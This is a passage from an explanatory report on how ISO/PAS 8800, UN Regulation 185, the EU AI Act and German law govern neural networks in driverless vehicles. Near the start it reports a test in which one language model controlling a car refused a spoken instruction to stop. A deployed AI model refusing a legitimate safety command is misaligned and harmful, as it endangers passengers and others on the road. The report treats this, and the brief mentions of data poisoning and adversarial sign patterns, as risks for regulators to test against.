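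Language models are a harder case. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, open-source software in which a language model turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle commands. They tried four models with 30 commands each. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answered in under 0.1 seconds, while others took many seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often they would happen on the road.

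ISO/PAS 8800 deals with refusals under "value alignment", meaning that the system's behaviour fits human values and expected human intent. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover found only a few short sections on value alignment and consider the proposed solutions incomplete. One is to specify values, which for a bought-in model usually means giving it written instructions. Another is to shape the model's behaviour through rewards during training, which is expensive and generally possible only for the developer.

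The life cycle is designed for developers who control the data and the training, but a carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model has little access to either. Fine-tuning the model for the car doesn't solve this because, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, it makes earlier validation obsolete. The carmaker can still test the finished system and restrict what it may do. For the shuttle, the simplest restriction would be to give the language model no control over the brakes.

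### The planned revision

ISO changed the specification's stage code to 90.92 on 10 February 2026. ISO defines this code as "Standard to be revised", so the committee plans to replace the 2024 edition but hasn't withdrawn it.

ISO originally planned a new specification in two parts. It abandoned the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) on 16 March and is preparing a series of full International Standards instead. It registered the first two projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (ISO, 2026) will contain the life cycle and general requirements that don't depend on the AI technology or its application.

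Later parts are to refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, and add examples of applications. Part 2 therefore won't set a threshold for detecting pedestrians at night, and the plans don't include one for later parts. International Standards often take about three years to write, so developers designing driverless vehicles now will probably have to work with the 2024 edition.

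## The 2026 UN regulations on automated driving systems

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to argue that their AI system is safe, but no law obliges them to follow it. Two UN instruments adopted in June 2026 legally require such an argument for the whole vehicle. Neither the instruments nor ISO/PAS 8800 specifies how safe a neural network has to be.

### Two agreements

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the same requirements twice, because the countries involved belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose parties recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under the 1998 Agreement, which has no mutual recognition and includes countries without type approval. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement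 took part in the vote on Regulation No. 185, which was unanimous. Thirteen parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for GTR 26.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected this to take about a month, but the United Nations (2026) formal notice, dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will then take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. A government can also accept the regulation but give notice that it won't apply it from that date.

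From then on, a manufacturer with an approval from one participating country can sell the vehicle type in the others without a second examination. National traffic law still determines where the vehicle may drive with nobody at the wheel.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish between features that need a "fallback user" to take over on request and features that don't. These correspond roughly to Levels 3 and 4. WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. In countries with type approval, this removes an obstacle to Level 4, because manufacturers of such vehicles have often needed an exemption.

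### The United States and China

A GTR doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a process for incorporating all or part of it into national law. A party that decides against this must give WP.29 the reason in writing.

The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that federal law requires American vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, whereas the GTR requires an argument that somebody has to judge. Such a requirement fits badly with self-certification. The American regulator is instead updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed chapters include safety management systems and safety cases, and the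 public can comment until July 2027. The GTR could therefore still influence American companies, but they would not have to follow it.

China, which helped to lead the drafting of the GTR, published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, except for automated parking. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, to all types from July 2028. China's representative had told WP.29's working party GRVA that the national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) says that manufacturers must improve safety assurance throughout the life cycle and carry out simulation, field and road tests. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance, which the UN drafters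 left for later.

### The safety management system

A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control safety from development until the vehicles leave service. The system needs periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

For a driving network, such a system might specify who may approve new training data, who investigates when the network fails to detect a pedestrian, and who can stop the release of a retrained version. An auditor can check that these procedures exist and that people follow them, but it is harder to determine whether they produce a good network.

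Some drafting changes favoured requirements that are easier to check. In July 2026, one proposal for the accompanying guidance removed the expectation that staff develop and maintain their competence through structured training, and focused instead on whether training plans exist and are kept up to date. Another proposal changed "effective communication channels" to "communication channels". These changes make audits more predictable, but having a training plan does not ensure that a manufacturer employs anyone who knows how to test a neural network.

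### The safety case

The regulations rely mainly on the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must define the ODD, identify the hazards and show that the vehicle handles them.

For a shuttle that must stop for pedestrians at night, the evidence might include the tests of its two cameras. The approval authority examines whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Sidley, the authority can also require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

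Conditions in an ODD can depend on each other. A shuttle might cope with heavy rain and with darkness but not with both at once. WMG, a research department of the University of Warwick, proposed clarifying in the guidance that such dependencies exist between particular values as well as between general attributes. For example, a manufacturer might limit the shuttle to 30 km/h in heavy rain at night. The clarification would be useful for neural networks because testing conditions separately can miss the combination in which a network fails.

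Regulation 185 may not always give the authority instructions for checking a claim. In a September 2026 paper, Britain's experts listed inconsistencies between the regulation's requirements and its part on assessment, including requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. They asked whether to align the assessment part with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

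### Simulation, track and road

Manufacturers must validate the system through simulation, track tests and road tests. Simulation can cover many rare events cheaply, track tests allow engineers to repeat dangerous situations, and road tests expose the system to situations that engineers did not think to simulate.

The regulations also require evidence that the simulation is credible. Suppose a network misses 10 of a million simulated pedestrians, and the developers then stage 3,000 matching encounters on a track. If the simulator were accurate, they would expect 0.03 misses and probably see none. If the network misses three, the measured miss rate is 100 times the simulated one, possibly because computer-generated pedestrians have sharper outlines than real ones. The simulation could still be useful for testing the planner, but it would provide little evidence about perception.

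The authority may run its own confirmatory tests. In draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed that assessors choose scenarios according to the feature, the ODD and the safety case. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and can be virtual if the simulation tools are capable of them. But if an authority uses the manufacturer's own simulator, its tests may share the manufacturer's errors.

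The required number of tests has not been settled. The Commission proposed judging how well the tests cover the ODD by the environment, the vehicle's abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. It acknowledged in a footnote that none of these is enough by itself. For tests of the fallback response, the Commission removed references to numbers of users and statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. Manufacturers would instead explain why they consider their scenarios sufficient. Elsewhere in the guidance, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to provide calculations for the number of participants in tests. If a manufacturer submits 30 successful runs when 299 would be needed to support its claim, an assessor can object but would have to make the statistical argument independently.

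### Monitoring and data recording

After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the results to update their hazard analysis. The guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, one of the few places where the drafters used numbers.

Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so the European Commission has studied "leading indicators", which measure risky situations. One is the distance to the vehicle ahead. Another is the time to collision,

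*T* = *d* / (*v* − *u*),

where *d* is the gap, *v* the speed of the vehicle behind and *u* the speed of the vehicle in front. A gap of 20 metres that closes at 5 m/s gives four seconds. The Commission tested such indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In distinguishing crashes from normal driving, distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the indicator ranks the crash as riskier about 88% of the time.

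That is promising, but the dataset comes from human drivers, and a neural network can fail in other ways. If a vehicle drives through a stop sign at an empty junction, neither indicator shows a problem. A manufacturer would need further indicators for such errors, for example mismatches between the camera data and the map.

If 1,000 vehicles run the same network, the first snow of the year could cause the same error in all of them at once, a risk that human drivers don't share. In October 2026 the Commission proposed an amendment that would require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

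Each vehicle must also have a data storage system for automated driving. Sidley reports that the system records safety-related performance data, protects the data against tampering and makes them available in standard formats through an electronic interface. The manufacturer must supply any information needed to interpret the data.

How much this helps after a crash depends on what the vehicle stores. A record of when the ADS was active and when it began to brake can establish the sequence of events. But investigators need the camera images and the exact software version to reproduce a network's error, and a duty to store performance data may not cover these.

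### A competent and careful human driver

Under the draft regulation that GRVA adopted in January 2026, an ADS must not expose anyone to unreasonable risk and must drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

This is stricter than matching the average driver, because average crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that careless drivers cover a tenth of all kilometres but cause half of the injury crashes. If *R* is the average number of such crashes per kilometre, the rate for everyone else is

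0.5*R* / 0.9 ≈ 0.56*R*.

An ADS with 30% fewer crashes than average would have a crash rate of 0.7*R*. It would be safer than human driving as a whole but less safe than the careful drivers.

The manufacturer chooses how to make the comparison with a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance that treats this driver as a general, technology-neutral concept. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may combine several approaches, and no approach is presumed better than another.

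One approach compares the ADS with a model of a reference driver, and the result can depend heavily on the model. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 24 metres. One who reacts in one second needs almost 28 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. An ADS that hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h does worse than the first driver but better than the second. Two manufacturers could therefore choose different but defensible reaction times and reach opposite conclusions about the same vehicle.

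The regulations also set general rules of behaviour alongside this benchmark. Sidley quotes one as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No test can prove that a vehicle will never cause one. In the draft guidance, SAE International proposed a practical interpretation of the rule for collisions during the manufacturer's road tests or confirmatory tests. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. Collisions after release would fall under the monitoring duty.

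### Why there are few fixed tests

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives no reason for this.

Fixed tests work well for narrow functions such as emergency braking, which an authority can check with a dummy at a few speeds. An ADS that drives through a whole city faces too many situations for a catalogue of tests to cover, and manufacturers could tune their networks to those tests. A test for a motorway lorry might also be meaningless for a campus shuttle. A safety case can address each vehicle's own ODD and doesn't become obsolete when developers change the technology.

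However, approvals become harder to compare, and mutual recognition makes this more serious. If one authority accepts a miss rate of one in 10,000 pedestrians and another demands one in a million, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the first. Other countries then accept the vehicles based on that authority's judgement. With a fixed test, a lenient authority would at least have to measure the same thing as the others.

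WP.29 is trying to reduce such differences with a non-binding guidance and interpretation document and a series of workshops. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that WP.29 could adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. The workshops, which began in October 2026, let authorities and manufacturers exchange interpretations and recommend amendments.

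China is adding a fixed test to its more general rules. The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes a draft mandatory standard for testing whether automated vehicles comply with traffic rules, and a draft law that would require them to pass such a test before market access. Combining the test with general rules seems reasonable, because traffic rules are specific enough to test and the safety case can cover situations where complying with them isn't enough.

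### What applies to neural networks

The regulations are meant to be technology-neutral. They require certain results and processes but, as Sidley notes, don't mandate any particular technology or set quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the November 2026 guidance doesn't list machine learning, training data or explainability among its topics.

A network's weaknesses still fall under the general duties. The table shows which duty could cover each property and what an assessor would have to decide.

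| Property | Duty that could cover it | What the assessor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of perception | Detecting and responding to relevant objects and events | How rare a missed pedestrian must be |
| Robustness to rain, dirt or low sun | Description of the ODD, safety case | How severe the tested conditions must be |
| Quality of training data | Safety management system, safety case | Whether the data represent the ODD |
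| Explainability | Root cause analysis, interpretation of stored data | When an explanation of an error is good enough |
| Resistance to attacks | UN Regulation 155, safety case | Which attacks are realistic enough to test |

The decisions in the last column are much the same ones that the German trial audit had to make for a single traffic-sign network.

WP.29's earlier document on AI gives only general guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) describes it as a set of definitions, an overview of industry uses, and general recommendations. The document also relates principles for AI to WP.29's general method for assessing automated vehicles.

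The document lost formal status as governments discussed it. In November 2023, GRVA's chair presented it as a draft resolution, and the representatives of Germany, OICA and SAE International wanted to give it official standing. By March 2024, GRVA had renamed it a guidance document because it was not mature enough. The representatives of Canada and the European Commission thought that even a guidance document needed no endorsement. WP.29 adopted it in June 2024 as "considerations". A successor, the AI reference document, is in preparation, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that it is not due to reach WP.29 as a working document until June 2027. The first applications under Regulation 185 may well come earlier, since GRVA's secretary said that a few manufacturers were already "in the starting blocks".

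### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules can point out that pedestrians care whether a shuttle stops, not whether it uses a neural network. A manufacturer that can't explain how its network works must provide other convincing evidence to get an approval. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, which knows the system best. It can use ISO/PAS 8800 to organise the evidence about the network, and the UN doesn't have to amend a treaty regulation every time developers adopt a new type of model.

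This argument assumes that the authority can recognise a bad safety case. Its staff would have to notice, for example, that a test set contains photographs of the same signs as the training set, or that a simulator makes pedestrians too easy to see. A manufacturer has no incentive to draw attention to such flaws and may not know about them. Without agreed criteria, an authority may accept or reject a case because it doesn't understand the network.

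End-to-end driving makes this problem worse. In October 2026, Japan presented an approach to end-to-end systems. It acknowledged that such systems may respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on detailed maps. Its concerns included the limited view into their decisions, results that are hard to reproduce and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident. This last difficulty directly affects the duty to analyse collisions. If engineers can't tell why a network steered into a parked car, they may retrain it on similar scenes and show that it no longer makes that error, but it is unclear whether this counts as dealing with the cause.

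Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the regulations. Because Japan co-chaired the drafting, its proposal is some evidence that the present rules are insufficient. It is weaker evidence that AI-specific rules are needed, since Japan has left that question open.

The Netherlands has proposed something in between. Manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover training data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring in operation. According to the Dutch presentation, this would avoid both product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update.

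An audited process for training data would fill a gap. But the second promise is hard to reconcile with the 2024 considerations, under which an update must not significantly modify a certified function without a new certification. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in scenes unrelated to the reason for the update. A good process makes such side effects less likely but can't rule them out, so it would be safer to exempt an update from new certification only if it passes a fixed set of regression tests, including some that the manufacturer has not seen.

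The dispute is partly about wording, because regulators can write specific criteria for the known weaknesses of neural networks and still keep the rules technology-neutral. For example, a regulation could require a vehicle to stop at a stop sign in 299 out of 299 approaches while a printed pattern of limited size covers part of the sign. This rule doesn't mention neural networks, although they are the systems most likely to fail it. The same is true of a rule that test evidence must be independent of the data used in development. Both rules would probably satisfy the mandate for the next phase of UN work, which requires proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral".

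China seems to be trying the other solution, which is to put AI-specific advice in separate documents. On 10 November 2026 its standards committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles for comment. They cover information security, data security, risk assessment, the development of end-to-end models, the testing of end-to-end systems, and technical requirements for driving systems that use AI. All six would be non-binding guidance, but assessors could compare a manufacturer's evidence with them, and the committee could replace them more easily than a mandatory standard.

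### Reactions

The representative of OICA, the carmakers' association, welcomed rules that connect the two agreements and their different certification systems, though carmakers still want more harmonisation. GRVA's chair, Richard Damm, rejected the suggestion that broad support had come at the expense of safety.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, was more cautious. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati described the regulations as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. Ammirati expects the true test to come from experience on the road. The FIA also wants clear liability rules and says responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

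The European Transport Safety Council, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have jointly asked for changes, most of which concern the moment when a person takes over. They want stronger warnings if the person doesn't respond, a gradual transfer of control, and an automatic end to any films or games the vehicle was showing. They would also let the ADS take back control if the person drives unsafely. These proposals matter a great deal at Level 3 but would do little for a driverless shuttle, in which nobody takes over.

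### What the UN left for later

The drafting group had already listed many unfinished matters before the vote. Several are important for Level 4, including remote assistance. A British paper suggests rules for what the ADS must do when it expects such help and doesn't get it. For example, a shuttle waiting for advice about an object on a level crossing needs a safe response if the connection fails.

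The list also includes a common vocabulary for describing ODDs, signals to people outside the vehicle, software updates, leading indicators of risk, and end-to-end AI. A further question is whether a supplier could obtain approval for an ADS alone, as a "separate technical unit", and sell it to several vehicle manufacturers. The British experts who examined this see an advantage in not repeating the same audit for every vehicle type, but warn that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. This could be a serious problem for neural networks, because their performance depends on where the vehicle manufacturer mounts the cameras.

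In November 2026, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States jointly asked WP.29 to authorise the second phase. The group's first meeting is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Under its proposed schedule, a first round of draft amendments is due by January 2028 and a final round by January 2029. If the schedule holds, authorities could assess neural networks under Regulation 185 for up to a year before GRVA receives the first proposals to change it.

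## European law: high-risk AI and the approval of driverless vehicles

The UN regulations on automated driving contain no requirements specific to AI. The European Union set such requirements in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. A network that drives a shuttle meets the Act's definition of high-risk AI, but most of the duties for high-risk AI don't apply to it directly. Driverless vehicles instead need approval under separate European rules and, in Germany, under a national law.

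### When a driving network counts as high-risk

Article 6(1) of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I (or be such a product itself), and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. Vehicles meet the second condition through type approval, so the classification depends on what counts as a safety component.

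The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety don't qualify.

A shuttle's pedestrian detector clearly qualifies, while software that only calculates the quickest route doesn't. Driver assistance may or may not qualify. A lane-keeping feature should, because it can steer a car into oncoming traffic. The traffic-sign display in the German trial audit is a borderline case, because a driver can ignore it but might also trust it when it shows the wrong speed limit.

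Fernández Llorca (2025) explains why the term "safety component" fits cars badly. EU machinery law reserves it for parts that a machine doesn't need in order to work, such as an emergency stop, but in an automated vehicle almost every AI function that matters for safety is also necessary for driving. The AI Act's broader definition avoids this problem. But an average car has more than 30,000 parts, and somebody still has to decide which of its AI systems could endanger people if they failed.

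### Why most duties don't apply directly

Annex I has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. Vehicles are in Section B, along with aircraft and trains. Under Article 2(2), the only parts of the Act that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products are the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and the closing articles, most of which amend other laws.

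Two of those amendments concern cars, and the European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109* pages reproduce them. They require the Commission, not manufacturers, to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components. A recital adds that the Commission should do so "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms".

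It is unclear how much this obliges the Commission to do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues write that vehicle rules must incorporate the requirements, and a recital of the Omnibus says this is expected to happen "in due course". But the clauses themselves are weaker, so the Commission could consider a requirement and conclude that existing vehicle rules already cover it.

The Commission also has no obligation to add AI requirements to vehicle law by a set date. When the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, it obliged the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

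Driver-assistance systems therefore do not simply fall under the Act's high-risk duties. Article 2(2) still excludes vehicles from these duties, even once the high-risk classification applies to them. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the European intelligent transport partnership ERTICO, mistakenly gives vehicle safety components as an example of products to which the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The mistake is understandable, because the Omnibus sets that date for all of Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, links the date to Section A only.

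Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late, and partly because member states were slow to set up the responsible authorities. The late standards give some support to critics of early rules, because legislators had written binding requirements before experts had agreed on how to meet them.

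### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The requirements still matter for vehicles, since the Commission has to consider them. They also resemble the 2023 German proposal. Article 15 explicitly mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples, two of the vulnerabilities for which that proposal recommends rules.

| Property | What the Act requires | Fit with a driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
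| Accuracy | An appropriate level throughout the life cycle, with declared metrics | Good, once somebody sets a limit |
| Robustness | Resilience to errors and faults, for example through backup systems | Good |
| Cybersecurity | Measures against attacks, including those specific to AI | Good, if tests cover the whole vehicle |
| Record-keeping | Automatic logs of relevant events | Good, but events alone may not explain an error |
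| Transparency | Outputs that the deployer can interpret, and instructions that describe the system's limits | Partial |
| Human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Poor without changes |

The Act doesn't define an "appropriate" level of accuracy in numbers. A vehicle rule that copied the word "appropriate" would leave the same gap as Requirement 7 of the German catalogue, where the auditors had to choose their own pass mark.

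The transparency requirement is for the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, which for a shuttle is probably the operator. The operator needs to know, for example, that the cameras perform poorly in fog, and can learn this from the instructions. But nobody interprets the network's outputs while the shuttle is driving, because the vehicle acts on them immediately. Engineers, approval authorities and accident investigators do need to interpret the outputs, so a vehicle rule should give them access to the evidence.

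### Oversight without a driver

Human oversight is practical for a system that advises a person. If software recommends rejecting a loan application, an employee can read the file and disagree. A driverless vehicle makes many decisions per second, and most of them are too urgent for anyone to review.

Suppose a remote supervisor is watching a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h. If the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a pedestrian and react, and the connection adds 0.3 seconds, the shuttle travels 25 metres before it starts to brake. On a wet road it needs another 24 metres to stop, which makes 49 metres in total. A shuttle that reacts by itself in half a second stops in 31 metres. A supervisor responsible for several vehicles would probably not be looking at the right screen when the pedestrian appeared.

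People can still oversee slower decisions. A supervisor can approve a detour for a stationary vehicle, suspend the service when snow is forecast, or stop the whole fleet after a serious error. Article 14 of the Act allows for this approach because it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the same article, a stop function should bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which is close to a Level 4 vehicle's minimal risk condition.

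German law already works this way. It requires a "Technical Supervision", a person who can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. The operator must prove that both interventions are possible "at all times" in the operating area. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper on reforming the legal framework, Germany's digital industry association Bitkom asks for the law to clarify that brief network interruptions don't breach this requirement. That is reasonable, because even a connection that works 99.9% of the time fails for 86 seconds a day, and the vehicle has to handle emergencies alone anyway. A long outage is more serious, because a stranded shuttle might block an ambulance while nobody can move it.

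Bitkom also wants companies to be allowed to act as the Technical Supervision, with clearly assigned roles for their staff. At present, only a natural person can do this. The change would suit large fleets that run day and night, but the rule should still make clear which employee can stop a given vehicle at any moment. Otherwise, each employee might assume that a colleague is responsible.

### European approval and the limit of 1,500

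The main European route to approval for Level 4 vehicles is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers type approval of the automated driving system in vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or between fixed points, and in cars that park themselves. The assessment is similar to the one in the UN regulations. Member states still decide where these vehicles may operate.

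Unlike the UN regulations, the European regulation gives an indicative target for the whole vehicle of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, although manufacturers may justify other measures. A fleet would have to operate for about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target. That would take 1,500 vehicles about three and a half years at 16 hours a day. An authority can't wait that long to approve a system, so it has to rely mostly on tests, simulation and the safety case.

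The fleet size in this example is also the legal limit under the small-series scheme, which lets manufacturers register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The limit reduces the harm a mistaken approval can cause, but it also makes development costs harder to recover and slows the collection of evidence.

In March 2026, the European Commission began to lift the limit, first for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added technical requirements for this use. It entered into force on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* followed in June and allows whole-vehicle approval of cars with automated valet parking in unlimited series, but robotaxis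 remain under the limit.

The parking rules limit the car to 30 km/h and require it to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, which can mean driving much more slowly. If a child could step out from between parked cars five metres ahead, a car with the shuttle's reaction time and brakes would have to drive at no more than about 17 km/h to stop in time.

Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in eight locations, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp, and check that the car stops for it. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a network detects only people at least one metre tall, the manufacturer could propose a dummy of that height, and the test would not cover crawling toddlers. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can add tests, so it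 could correct this if it noticed the problem.

### What the expert workshop found about testing

The study by Fernández Llorca and colleagues began with an online workshop of 21 academics. A smaller group, including several researchers from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, then examined cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness in more detail. The study's conclusions are expert opinion informed by the literature rather than experimental findings.

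The group contrasts two kinds of vehicle regulation. Conventional rules describe a test with a few conditions and set pass marks only for those conditions. Newer rules such as Regulation 2022/1426 require the system to work across a range of conditions, without limiting which tests an authority may run. The Commission and member states can also retest production vehicles after approval. This gives manufacturers a reason to build systems that work outside the published tests, if authorities carry out such checks.

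The group's main concern is whether test results apply to real traffic. Engineers can measure a test vehicle's position to within a centimetre, but it is much harder to prove that a dummy represents the people a network will have to detect. A system tuned to recognise standard dummies can still miss pedestrians who look or dress differently.

For example, suppose a network always detects the standard dummy but misses one in 20 people in long coats, and one in ten pedestrians wears such a coat. The vehicle would pass any number of dummy tests and still miss one in 200 pedestrians. Changing the dummy's clothes could reveal the problem quickly, but repeating the same test would not.

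Tests with more varied objects and scenarios cost more, and the group expects the effort to grow with the number of sensors and parameters. Systems that predict how people will behave are particularly difficult to test, because a dummy on a moving platform doesn't look around or hesitate before it crosses.

### Germany's separate approvals

In 2022, Germany added an implementing ordinance to its 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) first grants an operating permit for the vehicle. The vehicle's holder (the person or company that keeps it) then defines an operating area, which the responsible local or state authority must approve. The registration certificate restricts driverless operation to that area.

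Once the vehicle is in operation, the holder must also arrange a full inspection every 90 days and an extended pre-departure check that starts with a test drive. The people responsible for maintenance generally need a master mechanic's certificate or an engineering degree.

The ordinance allows a permit only if the vehicle neither impairs road safety nor endangers life and limb. No vehicle could meet this condition if it were read literally. Bitkom proposes a more realistic criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk, which the UN regulation and the industry standards use.

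Bitkom says Germany is stuck between trials and regular service while other countries move faster. It also complains that test permits in practice still require a responsible person in the vehicle, which prevents companies from gaining experience with empty vehicles. The Omnibus may help, because its new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of whether AI in vehicles meets the Act's high-risk requirements, under a plan agreed with the authority. Member states don't have to use this option, and those that do must first notify the Commission of their testing framework.

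### Which checks are duplicates?

Bitkom's main objection to the two German approvals is that some checks create work without making anyone safer. A local authority can demand new expert reports on vehicle abilities that the KBA has already examined. Bitkom wants local authorities to assess only whether the roads are suitable.

Some of the burden is hard to justify. If an operator adds one street to the operating area of 100 shuttles, it may have to change 100 registration certificates, even though the vehicles have not changed. Recording the operating area in a separate document, as Bitkom proposes, would avoid this without reducing safety.

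Local checks of the vehicle's performance are a different matter, because a neural network can perform differently from place to place. A shuttle might recognise traffic lights reliably in most cities but fail at one junction where the evening sun shines straight into its camera. The KBA can't have tested every junction, and an inspection of the road alone would not reveal the problem. The ordinance also sets a separate test for the operating area, which compares the danger with the usual risk of local traffic. Bitkom wants to delete this test because it considers it a repetition of the KBA's, but the test is narrower and more local.

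It would be better if the local authority accepted the KBA's evidence and asked only about features of the area that this evidence doesn't cover. Bitkom suggests that the KBA share its approval data on a digital platform, which would make it much easier to identify these features.

Bitkom considers the fixed 90-day inspection interval unnecessary because the vehicles monitor themselves continuously. Self-monitoring can detect a broken sensor, but probably not a network that misreads signs with high confidence. A general mechanical inspection wouldn't find that error either. A test drive past a fixed set of signs and dummies might, especially after a software update, so the content of the inspection matters more than its frequency.

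### The next European vehicle rules

The Commission adopted both of its March 2026 acts before its duty to consider the AI requirements took effect on 27 July, and their recitals don't mention the AI Act. However, Articles 107 and 109 of that Act now attach this duty to the provisions of vehicle law under which the Commission adopted them. If the Commission uses those provisions again to allow robotaxis in unlimited numbers, it will have to consider the requirements.

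UN Regulation 185 could provide the occasion. When the Commission changed several definitions in March, it already cited alignment with the UN framework as a reason. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that European vehicle law tends to refer to UN regulations because this harmonises requirements internationally. But a UN regulation becomes part of European approval for vehicles in unlimited series only after the Commission adds it to a list.

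It did this in the June act for UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, about 19 months after the EU published that regulation in its Official Journal in November 2024. If Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027 and the Commission again needs 19 months, manufacturers would have to wait until August 2028. This forecast is weak because it rests on one precedent, and the Commission could act faster for a technology that governments want to promote.

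Such a rule could limit how long a stranded vehicle may wait for a remote supervisor and how many vehicles one person may supervise. Simply copying the AI Act's article on human oversight into the rule would achieve little.

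## Robotaxis in service before AI-specific standards

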